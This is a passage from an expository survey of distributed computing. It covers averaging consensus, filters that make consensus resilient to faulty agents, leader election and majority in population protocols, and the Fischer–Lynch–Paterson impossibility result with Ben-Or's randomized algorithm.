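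An agent also cannot tell from its neighbours' numbers when to stop. At the start, agent 3 on the ring holds 0 and receives 0 from both sides, just as it would if the whole group agreed. On a longer ring, an agent can be in this position for many rounds.

Extra knowledge can solve both problems. Suppose the four agents know the network and that the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 12. The mean must then be a multiple of 1/4. After four rounds no error can exceed 1/9, which is less than half the gap between adjacent possible means, so each agent can round its number to the nearest multiple of 1/4 and stop with the exact answer.

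### Averaging with a small memory

These rules can require numbers with more and more digits. *Distributed anonymous discrete function computation and averaging* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, 2010) examines what deterministic agents can compute if their memory does not grow with the network. The agents have port numbers on a fixed network but know nothing about its size.

Agents that agree by averaging, like leaderless agents on a changing network, can compute only functions that depend on the proportion of agents with each input. They therefore cannot check whether exactly one of them is marked as leader, even if someone has already chosen the leader. Unlimited memory would not help.

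Hendrickx and colleagues also give an algorithm that brings the agents' values as close to the mean as possible while keeping them whole numbers. Each agent starts with as many pebbles as its input. It tracks the largest number of pebbles held by any agent and which link leads towards that agent. If the largest number exceeds its own by at least two, the agent sends a request along that link. An agent that receives the request and has at least two more pebbles than the sender gives away half the difference, rounded down.

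Suppose four agents start with 12, 0, 0 and 0 pebbles. Agent 1 may give six to agent 2, after which agent 2 gives three to agent 3 and agent 1 gives three to agent 4, leaving each agent with three. If agent 1 had started with 13, one agent would end up with four pebbles and the others with three, and all would output "between 3 and 4".

The process must end because every transfer reduces the sum of the squared differences from the mean by at least 2. In the example with 12 pebbles, that sum starts at 108, so there can be at most 54 transfers. For inputs up to *K*, the agents settle on the answer within order *n*²*K*² rounds, but they never detect that they have done so.

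The same algorithm can determine whether a majority votes yes. Agents that vote yes start with two pebbles and the others with none, so the mean is above 1 exactly when more than half vote yes. Three yes votes out of five give six pebbles and a mean of 1.2. The algorithm can also handle abstentions or find the second most popular of four options. More generally, agents can test any threshold on a weighted sum of the proportions of agents choosing each option, if the weights and the threshold are rational. Hendrickx and colleagues could not determine whether agents can test an irrational threshold, such as whether the share of yes votes is at most 1/√2, or about 71%.

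### One agent that does not move

Averaging depends on every agent following the rule. Suppose agent 1 on the ring of four has a broken sensor and always reports 12, while the others start at 0 and keep averaging. After ten rounds the others are all above 10, and after 20 they are all above 11.8. They converge to 12 because agent 1 never changes its number, even though they are the majority. If agent 1 always reported a million, they would converge to a million.

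Jadbabaie and colleagues prove the same for moving agents. If one agent keeps a fixed heading and the others are linked to it, directly or through one another, during every interval of bounded length, they all end up with its heading. Engineers can use this to steer a group through one member, and the others don't have to know which one it is. Here too, someone outside the system chooses the leader.

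Two stubborn agents with different numbers prevent agreement. For example, if agent 1 always reports 12 and agent 3 always reports 0, agents 2 and 4 settle at 6.

### Discarding the extremes

The usual defence is a filter. Each agent chooses a number *F* of faulty neighbours to guard against. In every round, it discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest numbers it receives and averages the rest with its own. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) traces the filter to earlier work on approximate agreement in fully linked networks, and also tests it on groups of language models. Agents don't need names to use the filter, but it assumes that a faulty agent cannot pose as several neighbours.

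Suppose five agents are all linked to one another. Four are honest and hold 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the fifth always reports 100. If the honest agents average all five values with equal weights, they reach 24.8 in one round and then keep moving towards 100. With *F* = 1, the agent at 0 receives 4, 8, 12 and 100, discards 4 and 100, and moves to (0 + 8 + 12)/3, or about 6.67. The other three honest agents all move to 8.

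An honest agent stays within the range of the honest numbers if at most *F* of its neighbours are faulty. If a false number survives the filter, the agent has discarded *F* numbers that are at least as high. At most *F* of these *F* + 1 numbers are false, so at least one of the discarded numbers is honest, and the false number can't exceed it. The same argument applies to the *F* lowest. But the filter also discards honest numbers, so the honest agents no longer settle on their mean. In the example, they end up between 6.67 and 8, while their mean was 6.

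On the ring of four, the filter would be useless, because with *F* = 1 each agent would discard both its neighbours' numbers and never change its own. Adding links does not always solve this. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network of two equal groups in which every agent is linked to all the others in its own group and to one partner in the other group. If each group has five agents, and one group holds 0 while the other holds 10, each agent receives only one number that differs from its own and discards it as an extreme. The groups never agree, even if every agent is honest, although splitting the network would require removing at least five agents.

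To rule out such a stalemate, Zhang and colleagues use a property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The filter works if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than *F* faulty neighbours. An agent with 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group discards at most 2*F* of their numbers, so it keeps at least one. The five fully linked agents are 3-robust, since the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside. The network of two groups is only 1-robust.

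*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that for every *F*, the filter fails on some 2*F*-robust networks. It works on some less robust networks, however, so (2*F* + 1)-robustness is sufficient but not necessary.

Anand and Pappas give an exact condition for networks with at most *F* Byzantine agents, each of which may send different numbers to different neighbours. The condition must hold whichever *F* or fewer agents are excluded as possibly faulty. For any two separate groups among the rest, at least one group must have a member that receives numbers from *F* + 1 or more of the remaining agents outside its group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) reports that a different robustness condition is exact if faulty agents must send the same number to all their neighbours. In *Formally verified asymptotic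 consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used the proof checker Coq to verify the filter's necessary and sufficient conditions. This was the first computer-checked proof of an algorithm whose agents only approach agreement.

It is hard to check whether a given network is robust enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for every *r* of 2 or more. But large random networks, in which every pair of agents is linked with the same probability, almost always become *r*-robust at about the density at which every agent has at least *r* links. For 1,000 agents and *F* = 1, Zhang and colleagues' formula puts this density at an average of about 11 links per agent.

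*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that agents also have to estimate the number of faulty agents, and that an existing network may have too few links. It proposes that each agent always give some weight to its starting number. The agents then never fully agree, but a stubborn neighbour cannot pull them all the way to its value. In a simulation with three links per agent and two malicious agents, this method did better than the filter.

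## A mixed population of simple agents

Averaging agents exchange numbers with their neighbours, whereas agents in a population protocol have no fixed neighbours and any two can meet. Angluin, Aspnes, Diamadi, Fischer and Peralta introduced the model in 2004, and the journal version followed in 2006. Each agent is in one of a small number of states. At every step, two of the *n* agents meet at random and see each other's states, and a fixed table, which is the whole program, gives their new states.

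Chemists can read the table as a list of reactions. The agents are molecules in a well-stirred liquid, each state is a kind of molecule, and each entry shows what two molecules become when they collide. In *Stable Leader Election in Population Protocols Requires Linear Time*, Doty and Soloveichik (2015) use this reading to study how a chemical system could produce an exact number of some molecule, as living cells seem able to do.

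In a real liquid, many pairs collide at the same moment, so counting interactions one by one overestimates how long a process takes. Researchers therefore divide the number of interactions by *n*, the number of agents, and call the result parallel time. In one unit of parallel time, each agent takes part in two interactions on average.

### Electing a leader with two states

The simplest election has the states L for leader and F for follower. All agents start in L, and only one rule changes anything:

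L + L → L + F.

When two leaders meet, one becomes a follower. The number of leaders can only fall, and it never reaches zero, because a leader becomes a follower only when it meets another leader.

Suppose *k* leaders are left. The first agent in the next meeting is a leader with probability *k*/*n*, and the second is then also a leader with probability (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). On average, it therefore takes

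*n*(*n* − 1) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

interactions until two leaders meet. The whole election takes the sum of these waits from *k* = *n* down to *k* = 2. Since 1/(*k*(*k* − 1)) = 1/(*k* − 1) − 1/*k*, almost everything cancels:

*n*(*n* − 1) × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*)] = *n*(*n* − 1)(1 − 1/*n*) = (*n* − 1)².

For 100 agents this is 9,801 interactions, or about 98 units of parallel time. Eliminating the last few leaders takes most of that time. The population goes from 100 leaders to ten in 891 interactions on average, but the last two leaders take 4,950 to meet.

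Agreement is much faster. Suppose each agent holds a 0 or a 1, and the only rule is 0 + 1 → 1 + 1. Researchers call this familiar method of passing on the largest input an epidemic. If *k* agents hold a 1, the next meeting converts another with probability 2*k*(*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)). If a single agent starts with a 1, adding up the waits as before gives an average of (*n* − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n* − 1)) interactions. For 100 agents, that is about 513 interactions, or 5 units of parallel time. For a million agents, agreement takes about 14 units, while the two-state election takes about a million.

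### How a meeting makes two agents different

The rule L + L → L + F gives different new states to two agents in the same state, which no program could do for the two machines on a wire. This is possible because the usual version of the model randomly makes one agent in each meeting the initiator and the other the responder, so the rule can let the initiator stay leader. Two agents therefore elect a leader in their first meeting, which matches the formula's value of (2 − 1)² = 1.

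Angluin's four processors on a ring had the same advantage, but opposite processors could stay alike forever because they never met. In a mixed population, any two leaders can meet, and if meetings are random, they eventually will with probability 1.

Agents can also use the two roles to toss a coin. An agent waits for its next meeting and counts initiator as heads and responder as tails. The table can therefore be deterministic, with all the randomness coming from the meetings.

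The winner of the two-state election never detects that it has won. Doty and Soloveichik give a short proof that no other table would let it do so, if the same table has to work for every *n*. As on a ring of unknown size, a large population can behave like two small ones. If its agents happen to meet only within two separate halves for long enough, each half produces an agent that wrongly concludes it is the only leader. Elections in this model therefore stabilise without terminating.

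### Why a fixed memory makes election slow

Doty and Soloveichik prove that any table whose number of states stays fixed as *n* grows needs parallel time at least proportional to *n* to elect a leader. The two-state rule is therefore optimal among such tables, up to a constant factor.

It is tempting to look only at the last step. To get rid of the second-to-last leader quickly, the population needs many agents that can convert it. The same agents could then convert the last leader too. But this argument fails if the table can also create leaders. Doty and Soloveichik give an example in which a few agents start in a special state R:

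- When two agents in R meet, one becomes a leader and the other starts an epidemic.
- The epidemic turns every remaining agent in R into a follower, so usually no second leader appears.
- If a second leader does appear, the two eventually meet and one steps down.

With 100 million agents, 100 of them in R, the first meeting of two R agents takes about 10,000 units of parallel time, and the epidemic adds a few dozen more at most. The two-state rule would take 100 million. This does not contradict the theorem, because somebody has to prepare the rare R agents beforehand. The proof has to show that a population of identical agents cannot quickly prepare them on its own.

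Identical agents soon spread over all the states that their transition table can produce. With high probability, the population passes through a mixture in which every such state, including the leader state, has at least a fixed share of the agents. To elect a leader, the population must then reduce many leaders to one.

A meeting is a bottleneck if both agents are in rare states, meaning states held by at most some fixed number of agents. The next meeting is a bottleneck with probability of order 1/*n*², so a bottleneck takes order *n* units of parallel time to happen. An election that takes less than linear time must therefore have some route from the mixture to a single leader without a bottleneck.

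On such a route, every state that goes from common to rare must lose its agents in meetings with partners in common states. Doty and Soloveichik show that these disappearing states can be ordered so that, for each one, some meeting on the route removes an agent from it without involving any state earlier in the order. Adding more of these meetings at the end of the route empties the states one by one, including the leader state. The added meetings may need a few more partners than the population has, so a second population of the same size is mixed in from the start to supply them.

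The doubled population ends up without a leader, and all its agents are in states that can be arbitrarily common in a population with a settled leader. These agents can never produce a new leader among themselves, because agents in the same states could then produce a second leader in the population that already has one. The table therefore fails to elect a leader in the doubled population, although it was supposed to work for every *n*.

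The proof also applies to electing exactly 256 leaders, or any other fixed number. In chemical terms, a mixture needs linear time to make an exact number of molecules of some kind with certainty, but all the molecules of that kind can disappear in logarithmic time if each decays on its own.

### More memory, less time

The theorem does not rule out fast protocols whose number of states grows with *n*. *Polylogarithmic-Time Leader Election in Population Protocols* (Alistarh and Gelashvili, 2015) gave the first fast protocol of this kind. Each leader keeps raising a number and drops out when it meets a leader with a higher one. Agents that have dropped out become followers and carry the numbers of the remaining leaders. A leader also drops out if it meets a follower carrying a higher number than its own, so one leader can eliminate another without meeting it directly.

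Alistarh, Aspnes and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Space Trade-offs in Population Protocols*, then found how little memory is too little. With fewer than about ½ log log *n* states, an election still takes nearly linear time. Gąsieniec and Stachowiak (2017), in *Fast Space Optimal Leader Election in Population Protocols*, showed that a constant multiple of log log *n* states is enough for a fast election, and Gasieniec, Stachowiak and Uznański (2018), in *Almost logarithmic expected-time space optimal leader election in population protocols*, made it faster. Berenbrink, Giakkoupis and Kling (2020), in *Optimal Time and Space Leader Election in Population Protocols*, reached the limit for both resources. Apart from constant factors, the results are as follows:

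| Protocol | States per agent | Parallel time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state rule | 2 | *n* |
| Alistarh and Gelashvili | log³ *n* | log³ *n* |
| Gąsieniec and Stachowiak | log log *n* | log² *n* |
| Gasieniec and colleagues | log log *n* | log *n* × log log *n* |
| Berenbrink and colleagues | log log *n* | log *n* |

Sudo and Masuzawa prove in *Leader Election Requires Logarithmic Time in Population Protocols* (2019) that an election takes at least order log *n* time, however much memory the agents have and even if every agent knows *n*. If all agents start as leaders, the bound holds because all but one must have at least one meeting before they can step down, and by chance some agents wait order log *n* units of time for their first. The bound is harder to prove when all agents start as followers, because in principle only one agent has to change.

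The fast protocols eliminate candidates in rounds, much as Itai and Rodeh's processors do on an asynchronous ring. In each round, every remaining candidate tosses a coin. News of any heads spreads through the population as an epidemic, and candidates that tossed tails drop out when it reaches them. If no candidate tosses heads, they all stay, so a round never removes the last candidate. Each round cuts the average number of surplus candidates by at least half. With eight candidates at the start, the average surplus after five rounds is at most a quarter of a candidate.

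A round must last long enough for the epidemic to reach everybody, so agents need a common sense of time although nothing gives them one. The phase clock solves this with a small group of agents that drive it, which researchers call a junta. Every agent stores an hour on a dial, say from 0 to 11:

- An ordinary agent that meets an agent with a later hour adopts that hour. An agent at 3 that meets one at 5 moves to 5. "Later" means ahead by at most half the dial, so an agent at 11 that meets one at 1 moves to 1.
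- A junta member goes one hour further than the agent it meets, unless it is already there or beyond. At 5, it moves to 6 if it meets another agent at 5, and stays at 5 if it meets one at 3.

Only junta members can open a new hour. If there are at most *n*^(1 − ε) of them for some constant ε > 0, the latest hour has to spread to many agents before a junta member is likely to meet an agent that has reached it. This spreading takes order log *n* parallel time, so a full turn of the dial is about long enough for one round of coin tosses. The number of hours does not depend on the population size.

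The population has to select the junta first, and this is one place where it needs log log *n* states. Each agent has a level, which goes up by one when the agent meets another whose level is at least as high. The share of agents that reaches each level is roughly the square of the share that reached the level before, so if a quarter reach one level, about 1/16 reach the next, then 1/256 and then 1/65,536. About log log *n* levels are therefore enough to produce a small enough junta. For a billion agents, log₂ log₂ *n* is about 5.

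Halving a large set of candidates would take order log *n* rounds of order log *n* units each. Berenbrink and colleagues avoid this by first cutting the candidates down to a small number in a fixed number of steps. A junta of at most about √*n* agents recruits others in a slow epidemic. Once the epidemic includes about √*n* agents, two of them are likely to meet, which starts a second epidemic, four times as fast, that stops the recruiting. While the fast epidemic grows from one agent to *n*, the slow one grows by a factor of only about *n*^(1/4), which leaves about *n*^(3/4) recruits whatever the junta's original size. About √*n* of these soon meet another recruit, and only a few of those soon meet each other. In a population of a trillion, the numbers are roughly a billion, a million and a few, ignoring factors that depend on log *n*.

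Each of the few candidates left then tosses a coin until it gets tails, and those with the longest run of heads stay. This leaves a constant number of candidates on average, so the ordinary rounds of coin tosses usually take only a few more turns of the clock.

The agents' clocks have a small chance of drifting apart, so the protocol keeps a version of the two-state rule as a backup. The backup is slow but always leaves exactly one leader, and it is needed so rarely that the average time stays of order log *n*. The agents must also start with an estimate of log log *n* that is right to within a constant. According to Berenbrink and colleagues, Kosowski and Uznański have a fast election that uses a constant number of states but fails with a small probability.

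### When only some pairs can meet

The trade-off between memory and time depends on which agents can meet. In a star, one agent in the centre can meet all the others, which cannot meet one another. *Near-Optimal Leader Election in Population Protocols on Graphs* (Alistarh, Rybicki and Voitovych, 2022) notes that agents with a constant number of states can elect a leader in a star in a single interaction. All agents start in a neutral state, and when two neutral agents meet, one becomes the leader and the other a follower. Every meeting involves the centre, which is no longer neutral after the first, so the rule never applies again. On other networks, even the fastest possible election can take on the order of *n*³ interactions.

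*Near-optimal population protocols on bounded-degree trees* (Rybicki and Vacus, 2026) gives a more general case in which extra memory brings almost no benefit. On a tree where each agent has at most a fixed number of links, agents with a constant number of states can elect a leader in order *Dn* interactions, where *D* is the largest distance between two agents. No protocol can do better, however much memory it uses. On a path, this means order *n*² interactions, compared with about *n*³ for earlier constant-memory protocols.

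The agents first pick random colours until each agent's neighbours all have different colours, so that the agent can tell them apart. They then point every link towards a common root, using their random roles in each meeting to settle any disagreement. Every agent starts with a leader token, and the tokens move towards the root. When two tokens meet, one disappears. This is faster than letting the tokens wander at random until they collide, because they all move to the same place.

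### What a population can decide

A population can also answer questions about its inputs, such as whether at least five birds in a flock have a raised temperature. Each bird's sensor stores a number from 0 to 5, starting at 1 if the bird is ill and 0 if it is not. When two birds meet, one takes the sum of their numbers and the other goes to 0. If the sum is 5 or more, both go to 5 instead, and the 5 then spreads to every bird through later meetings. With four ill birds, the numbers always add up to 4, so no bird ever reaches 5. With five or more, some pair that meets eventually has a sum of at least 5. Each sensor needs only six states, whatever the size of the flock.

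Agents that compute by averaging can determine only proportions, so they cannot answer this question. A population can answer it because two agents in the same state play different roles when they meet, so one can collect what the other gives up.

Another question is whether the number of agents in some group is odd. *Efficient Stable Population Protocols for Parity and Beyond* (Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-state protocol that adds one bit to each of the states L and F. Members of the group start as leaders with the bit 1, and all other agents start as followers with the bit 0. When two leaders meet, one becomes a follower and the other keeps the sum of their bits, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Followers copy the bit of any leader they meet. If the group has three members, the first meeting between two leaders leaves one of them as a leader with the bit 0. When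 that leader meets the third, the one that remains a leader has the bit 1, which means the number is odd.

Angluin and colleagues proved that thresholds and remainders are the only building blocks. A population with a constant number of states can decide exactly the semilinear predicates. These are the yes-or-no questions that one can put together, using "and", "or" and "not", from two kinds of question about the numbers of agents with each input:

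- whether a weighted sum of the numbers, with whole-number weights, reaches some threshold (for example, whether there are at least twice as many As as Bs);
- whether such a sum leaves a given remainder on division by a fixed number.

A population with constant memory therefore cannot decide whether the number of As is a perfect square, because the gaps between squares keep growing and no combination of thresholds and remainders can produce such gaps. Starting with a leader does not let the population decide anything more, although it can speed up the computation.

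The four-state parity protocol takes parallel time of order *n* log *n*. Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and colleagues reduce this to order log³ *n*, using order log³ *n* states. In their protocol, the agents elect a leader, create groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on agents, and use these groups like the weights of a balance. To weigh a group of 13, the agents put 8 on the other side, add 4, then add 2 and take it off again because 14 is too much. They need the weight of 1 to balance 13, so the number is odd. If the agents detect an error, they switch to the four-state protocol, so the answer is always correct in the end.

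*Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols* (Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and Stachowiak, 2026) extends this method to general programs. A population can run any program for an ordinary computer with words of order log *n* bits, if the program's running time and number of registers are polynomial in the word length. The number of states and the parallel time both stay within a power of log *n*. For example, the agents can multiply two input counts, which is impossible with a constant number of states.

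### Majority, roughly and exactly

Suppose every agent starts with a vote for A or B, and all of them should end up with the more popular option. Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat found a protocol with three states, A, B and blank. When agents with opposite votes meet, the responder becomes blank. When a blank agent meets one with a vote, it adopts that vote.

The agents agree in parallel time of order log *n*, with high probability, but not always on the majority's choice. According to Gąsieniec and colleagues, the original analysis needed a lead well above √*n* log *n* votes, and Condon and colleagues lowered this to order √(*n* log *n*). For a million agents, the lower figure is a few thousand votes. A lead of 520,000 to 480,000 is large enough, but with 500,100 votes against 499,900, random variation in the order of the meetings can easily wipe out the lead, and the agents may all settle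 on the minority's choice.

A fourth state makes the answer exact. The agents now have strong votes, A and B, and weak ones, a and b, and everyone starts with a strong vote:

- A + B → a + b
- A + b → A + a
- B + a → B + b

The first rule removes one strong vote from each side, so the difference in strong votes never changes. With three As and two Bs, two such meetings leave one A, two a's and two b's, and the remaining A then converts both b's. The majority always wins, even if it leads by a single vote. In a tie, no strong votes remain, and the agents may be left with a mixture of a and b. *Ranking Opinions with Few States in Population Protocols* (Breitkopf, Dallot and colleagues, 2026) reports that every exact protocol needs at least four states.

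The protocol is slow when the vote is close. With a margin of one, the last B has only two As left to meet, which takes about *n*/4 units of parallel time on average. Faster exact protocols amplify the margin. After opposite votes have cancelled, each remaining vote passes a copy to an agent without one, which doubles the difference, so ten doublings turn a margin of one into 1,024. In 2021, Doty and colleagues built on this approach with a protocol that is always correct and needs order log *n* states and order log *n* parallel time. The time is optimal. The number of states is also optimal among protocols that meet certain technical conditions, and Rybicki and Vacus say all known protocols for fully mixed populations meet them. On trees with a limited number of links per agent, Rybicki and Vacus again use constant memory, and their protocol takes order *n*² log *n* interactions. A votes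 and B votes both move towards the root and cancel when they meet.

With *k* options, the number of states becomes the main difficulty. Breitkopf and colleagues note that tiny sensors have little memory, that chemical systems should involve few kinds of molecules, and that the risk of errors in DNA implementations grows with the number of states. The best earlier protocol that always finds the most popular of *k* options needed order *k*⁷ states. Their protocol needs *k*³, or 27 for three options. Any such protocol needs at least order *k*².

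Each agent remembers its own option and points to an option, which is initially its own. The options have a fixed circular order, such as red, blue, green and back to red. A pointer's length is the number of steps forward from the agent's own option to the one it points to, and a pointer to the agent's own option has length *k*. When two agents meet, they swap pointers if doing so reduces the minimum of the two lengths.

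Suppose there are three red agents, two blue and one green. A red and a blue agent meet and swap, so that red points to blue and blue to red. The blue agent then meets the green one and they swap, so that blue points to green and green to red. These three agents now form a circle. The second red agent and the other blue one form a circle of two, and the third red agent can only keep pointing to itself. In the end, only agents with the most popular option point to themselves, and the others copy the answer from them. In a variant with 2*k*⁴ states, every agent learns the rank of its own option.

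### Recovering from any starting state

All the elections so far require the agents to start in a suitable state. The two-state rule, for example, never produces a leader if every agent starts as a follower. Sudo, Eguchi and colleagues (2020), in *Time-optimal Loosely-stabilizing Leader Election in Population Protocols*, note that self-stabilising election is impossible in a mixed population unless the agents know *n* exactly.

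To see why, suppose one table could recover in populations of both 50 and 100 agents. Let a population of 100 settle on a leader, and choose 50 of the other agents. By chance, these 50 may meet only one another for any length of time. They then behave like a population of 50 without a leader, so the table must eventually make one of them leader. The 100 agents now have two leaders, which contradicts the assumption that they had settled. The same argument applies to any two sizes, so each table can work for only one population size. The synchronous nodes in Blin and colleagues' self-stabilising algorithm need only a bound, because news of a leader reaches them within a limited number of rounds.

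Agents that know *n* can recover by taking ranks from 1 to *n*, with rank 1 as the leader. If no agent has rank 1, or more than one does, some rank must occur twice. Cai, Izumi and Wada's protocol has only one rule, which is that when two agents with the same rank meet, one of them moves to the next rank, or back to 1 if their rank is *n*. Three agents that all start with rank 1 go to 1, 1, 2, then to 1, 2, 2 and finally to 1, 2, 3. The protocol has *n* states, the smallest number possible, but takes order *n*² units of parallel time.

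*Complementary Time–Space Tradeoff for Self-Stabilizing Leader Election* (Sudo, 2025) reports that a single additional state reduces the time to order *n*^(7/4) log² *n*, and that a constant multiple of *n* states reduces it to order *n*. Protocols whose agents eventually stop changing state cannot be faster than order *n*, because the only sign of an error may be two agents with the same rank, which take about *n*/2 units of time to meet.

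To find duplicates sooner, the agents have to keep exchanging information after they have settled. In *A Space-Time Trade-off for Fast Self-Stabilizing Leader Election in Population Protocols*, Austin, Berenbrink and colleagues (2025) let each agent send out many messages that carry its rank and a random string. Whenever an agent comes across a message with its own rank, it compares the string with its record, then replaces the string and records the new one. If another agent has the same rank, it changes some of these messages too, so the first agent eventually finds a string that does not match its record, even if the two agents never meet.

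The fastest version, by Austin and colleagues, takes parallel time of order log *n* but needs order *n*² log *n* bits of memory per agent. An ordinary election reaches the same speed with only order log log *n* states. Sudo showed that order log *n* bits per agent, or a number of states polynomial in *n*, is enough to recover in slightly less than linear time.

If the leader doesn't have to stay forever, the agents don't need to know *n* exactly. They need only an upper bound on *n* that is at most some fixed power of *n*. Sudo and colleagues use a countdown to detect a missing leader. When two agents meet, both set their timers to one less than the larger of the two. A leader keeps its own timer high, so while it exists the others' timers run out only with very small probability. If there is no leader, the timers run out and an agent becomes the new leader. For any chosen τ ≥ 1, a single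 leader emerges in parallel time of order τ log *n* on average and then keeps its position for at least order *n*^τ. With 1,000 agents and τ = 10, that is of order 10³⁰ units.

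## Processes that crash or lie

Giving agents names removes most of the obstacles described so far, but it does not protect the group against failures. Researchers call the agents processes because each is a program running on its own computer. A process crashes when it stops permanently without warning. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus when even one process might crash, whether or not the processes have names.

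### One possible crash

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published the proof in 1985 in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. Their example was a database spread over several computers, which must all record a transaction or all discard it. In their model, each process has a name and an input of 0 or 1. The network delivers every message intact, but after any delay and in any order. The processes have no clocks, so they cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one. The theorem applies even if only one process has to decide, as long as no two decide differently and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes.

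The system's state consists of every process's memory and all messages in transit. A state is open if it can still lead to either outcome. The proof shows that some starting state is open, and that an adversary who controls the delays can keep the system in open states forever.

Three processes can start with inputs 000, 001, 011 or 111. Under the usual validity condition, 000 leads to 0 and 111 leads to 1. If no starting state were open, the outcome would have to switch somewhere along this list, say between 001 and 011. These differ only in the second process's input. If that process crashes before it sends anything, the other two behave the same in both cases and decide the same value. At least one of these two states must therefore be open.

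Now take any open state and any message *m* on its way to a process P. The adversary can always deliver *m*, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the system open. Suppose this were false, so that delivering *m* always settled the outcome, and suppose that delivering it immediately settled on 0. Since 1 is still possible, there is some series of other steps after which delivering *m* settles on 1. That series must contain a single step *s* such that delivering *m* just before *s* gives 0 and delivering it just after *s* gives 1. There are two cases:

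- If *s* takes place at another process, the order of *s* and *m* makes no difference to the resulting state. That state would have to lead to both 0 and 1.
- If *s* takes place at P, let P fall silent just before it. The others must decide without P, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow. If the others decide 0, P can now wake, perform *s* and receive *m*, which settles on 1. If they decide 1, P can receive *m* straight away, which settles on 0.

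Both cases lead to a contradiction. The adversary can therefore cycle through the processes, each time delivering the oldest message waiting for that process (or letting it take a step without one) at a moment that keeps the system open. Every message arrives and no process crashes, yet no process decides. The processes fail to decide because none can ever safely wait for a particular message, whose sender might have crashed.

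Fischer and colleagues observed that the database protocols of the time all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow computer could hold up all the others indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every such protocol has this window. The theorem also covers anonymous processes, because named processes can run any anonymous program by ignoring their names.

Fischer and colleagues also give an algorithm that always lets the live processes decide, provided that a majority is alive at the start and none dies later. With five processes, each announces its name and waits to hear from two others. The processes then exchange lists of whom they heard from, until each can identify the same core group of at least three, whose inputs determine the decision. The algorithm uses the names to describe who heard from whom.

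The theorem shows that an endless run exists, not that one is likely. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways later work got around the theorem: random choices, assumptions about timing, failure detectors (services that report suspected crashes), and shared operations more powerful than reading and writing.

### Ben-Or's algorithm

The random solution came quickly. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave an algorithm for *n* processes of which at most *f* may crash, where *f* is less than *n*/2. Each process has a preference, which at first is its input, and repeats the following round:

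1. It sends its preference to all processes, including itself. This message is its report.
2. It waits for *n* − *f* reports from the current round. If more than *n*/2 of them contain the same value *v*, it sends everyone a proposal for *v*. Otherwise it sends everyone a blank proposal.
3. It waits for *n* − *f* proposals from the current round. If at least *f* + 1 are for *v*, it decides *v*. If at least one is for *v*, it takes *v* as its preference for the next round. If all are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next preference.

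A process never waits for more than *n* − *f* messages, because the other *f* processes may be dead.

Two processes cannot propose different values in the same round, because each value would need reports from more than half of all processes, and at least one process would have had to report both. If a process decides *v*, it has received at least *f* + 1 proposals for *v*. Every other process misses at most *f* proposals, so it receives at least one for *v* and takes *v* as its preference. In the next round all reports contain *v*, and every process that is still running decides *v*. If all processes start with *v*, the same reasoning shows that they decide *v* in the first round, which gives validity.

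The algorithm, like every other, needs a majority of the processes to keep working. If half the processes could crash, each half would have to be able to decide without hearing from the other. If one half started with only 0s and the other with only 1s, and messages between them were slow enough, the two halves would decide differently.

### Three processes, one of which may crash

Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) gives the algorithm for *n* = 2*f* + 1, where each process waits for *f* + 1 messages. With three processes and one possible crash, each process waits for two reports and makes a proposal only if they match. It then waits for two proposals. If both are for the same value, it decides on that value.

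Suppose that processes A, B and C have inputs 0, 1 and 1. The first round might go as follows:

| Process | Preference | Reports received | Proposal sent | Proposals received | Next preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 from A, 1 from B | blank | blank from A, blank from B | 0, by coin toss |
| B | 1 | 0 from A, 1 from B | blank | blank from B, 1 from C | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 from B, 1 from C | 1 | blank from A, 1 from C | 1 |

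The preferences are again 0, 1 and 1. If A now crashes, B and C receive each other's reports, both propose 1, each receive two proposals for 1, and decide. If A stays alive, the adversary can repeat the delays of the first round, but this works only as long as A's coin keeps coming up 0. Once it comes up 1, all three preferences are equal and the next round ends in a decision.

More elaborate delays can hold the processes up for longer. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) gave the first full proof that the algorithm works for every *f* below *n*/2 against a strong adversary, who sees every message, memory and past coin toss. Whatever the adversary does, some outcome of the coin tosses in each pair of rounds leaves every process with the same preference. A pair of rounds contains at most 2*n* tosses, so this outcome has a probability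 of at least 1 in 4^*n*. The processes therefore decide with probability 1, but the bound on the average number of rounds is of order 4^*n*, which is 64 for three processes and about a million for ten.

Ben-Or proves that the average number of rounds stays constant if *f* is at most of order √*n*. If all processes toss coins, one value often gets a lead of order √*n* by chance, which is large enough for every process to detect despite the missing messages. Suppose there are 100 processes, of which five may crash. If 56 prefer the same value, any 95 reports include at least 51 for that value, so every process proposes it. When all 100 toss coins, the probability that at least 56 get the same result is about 27%.

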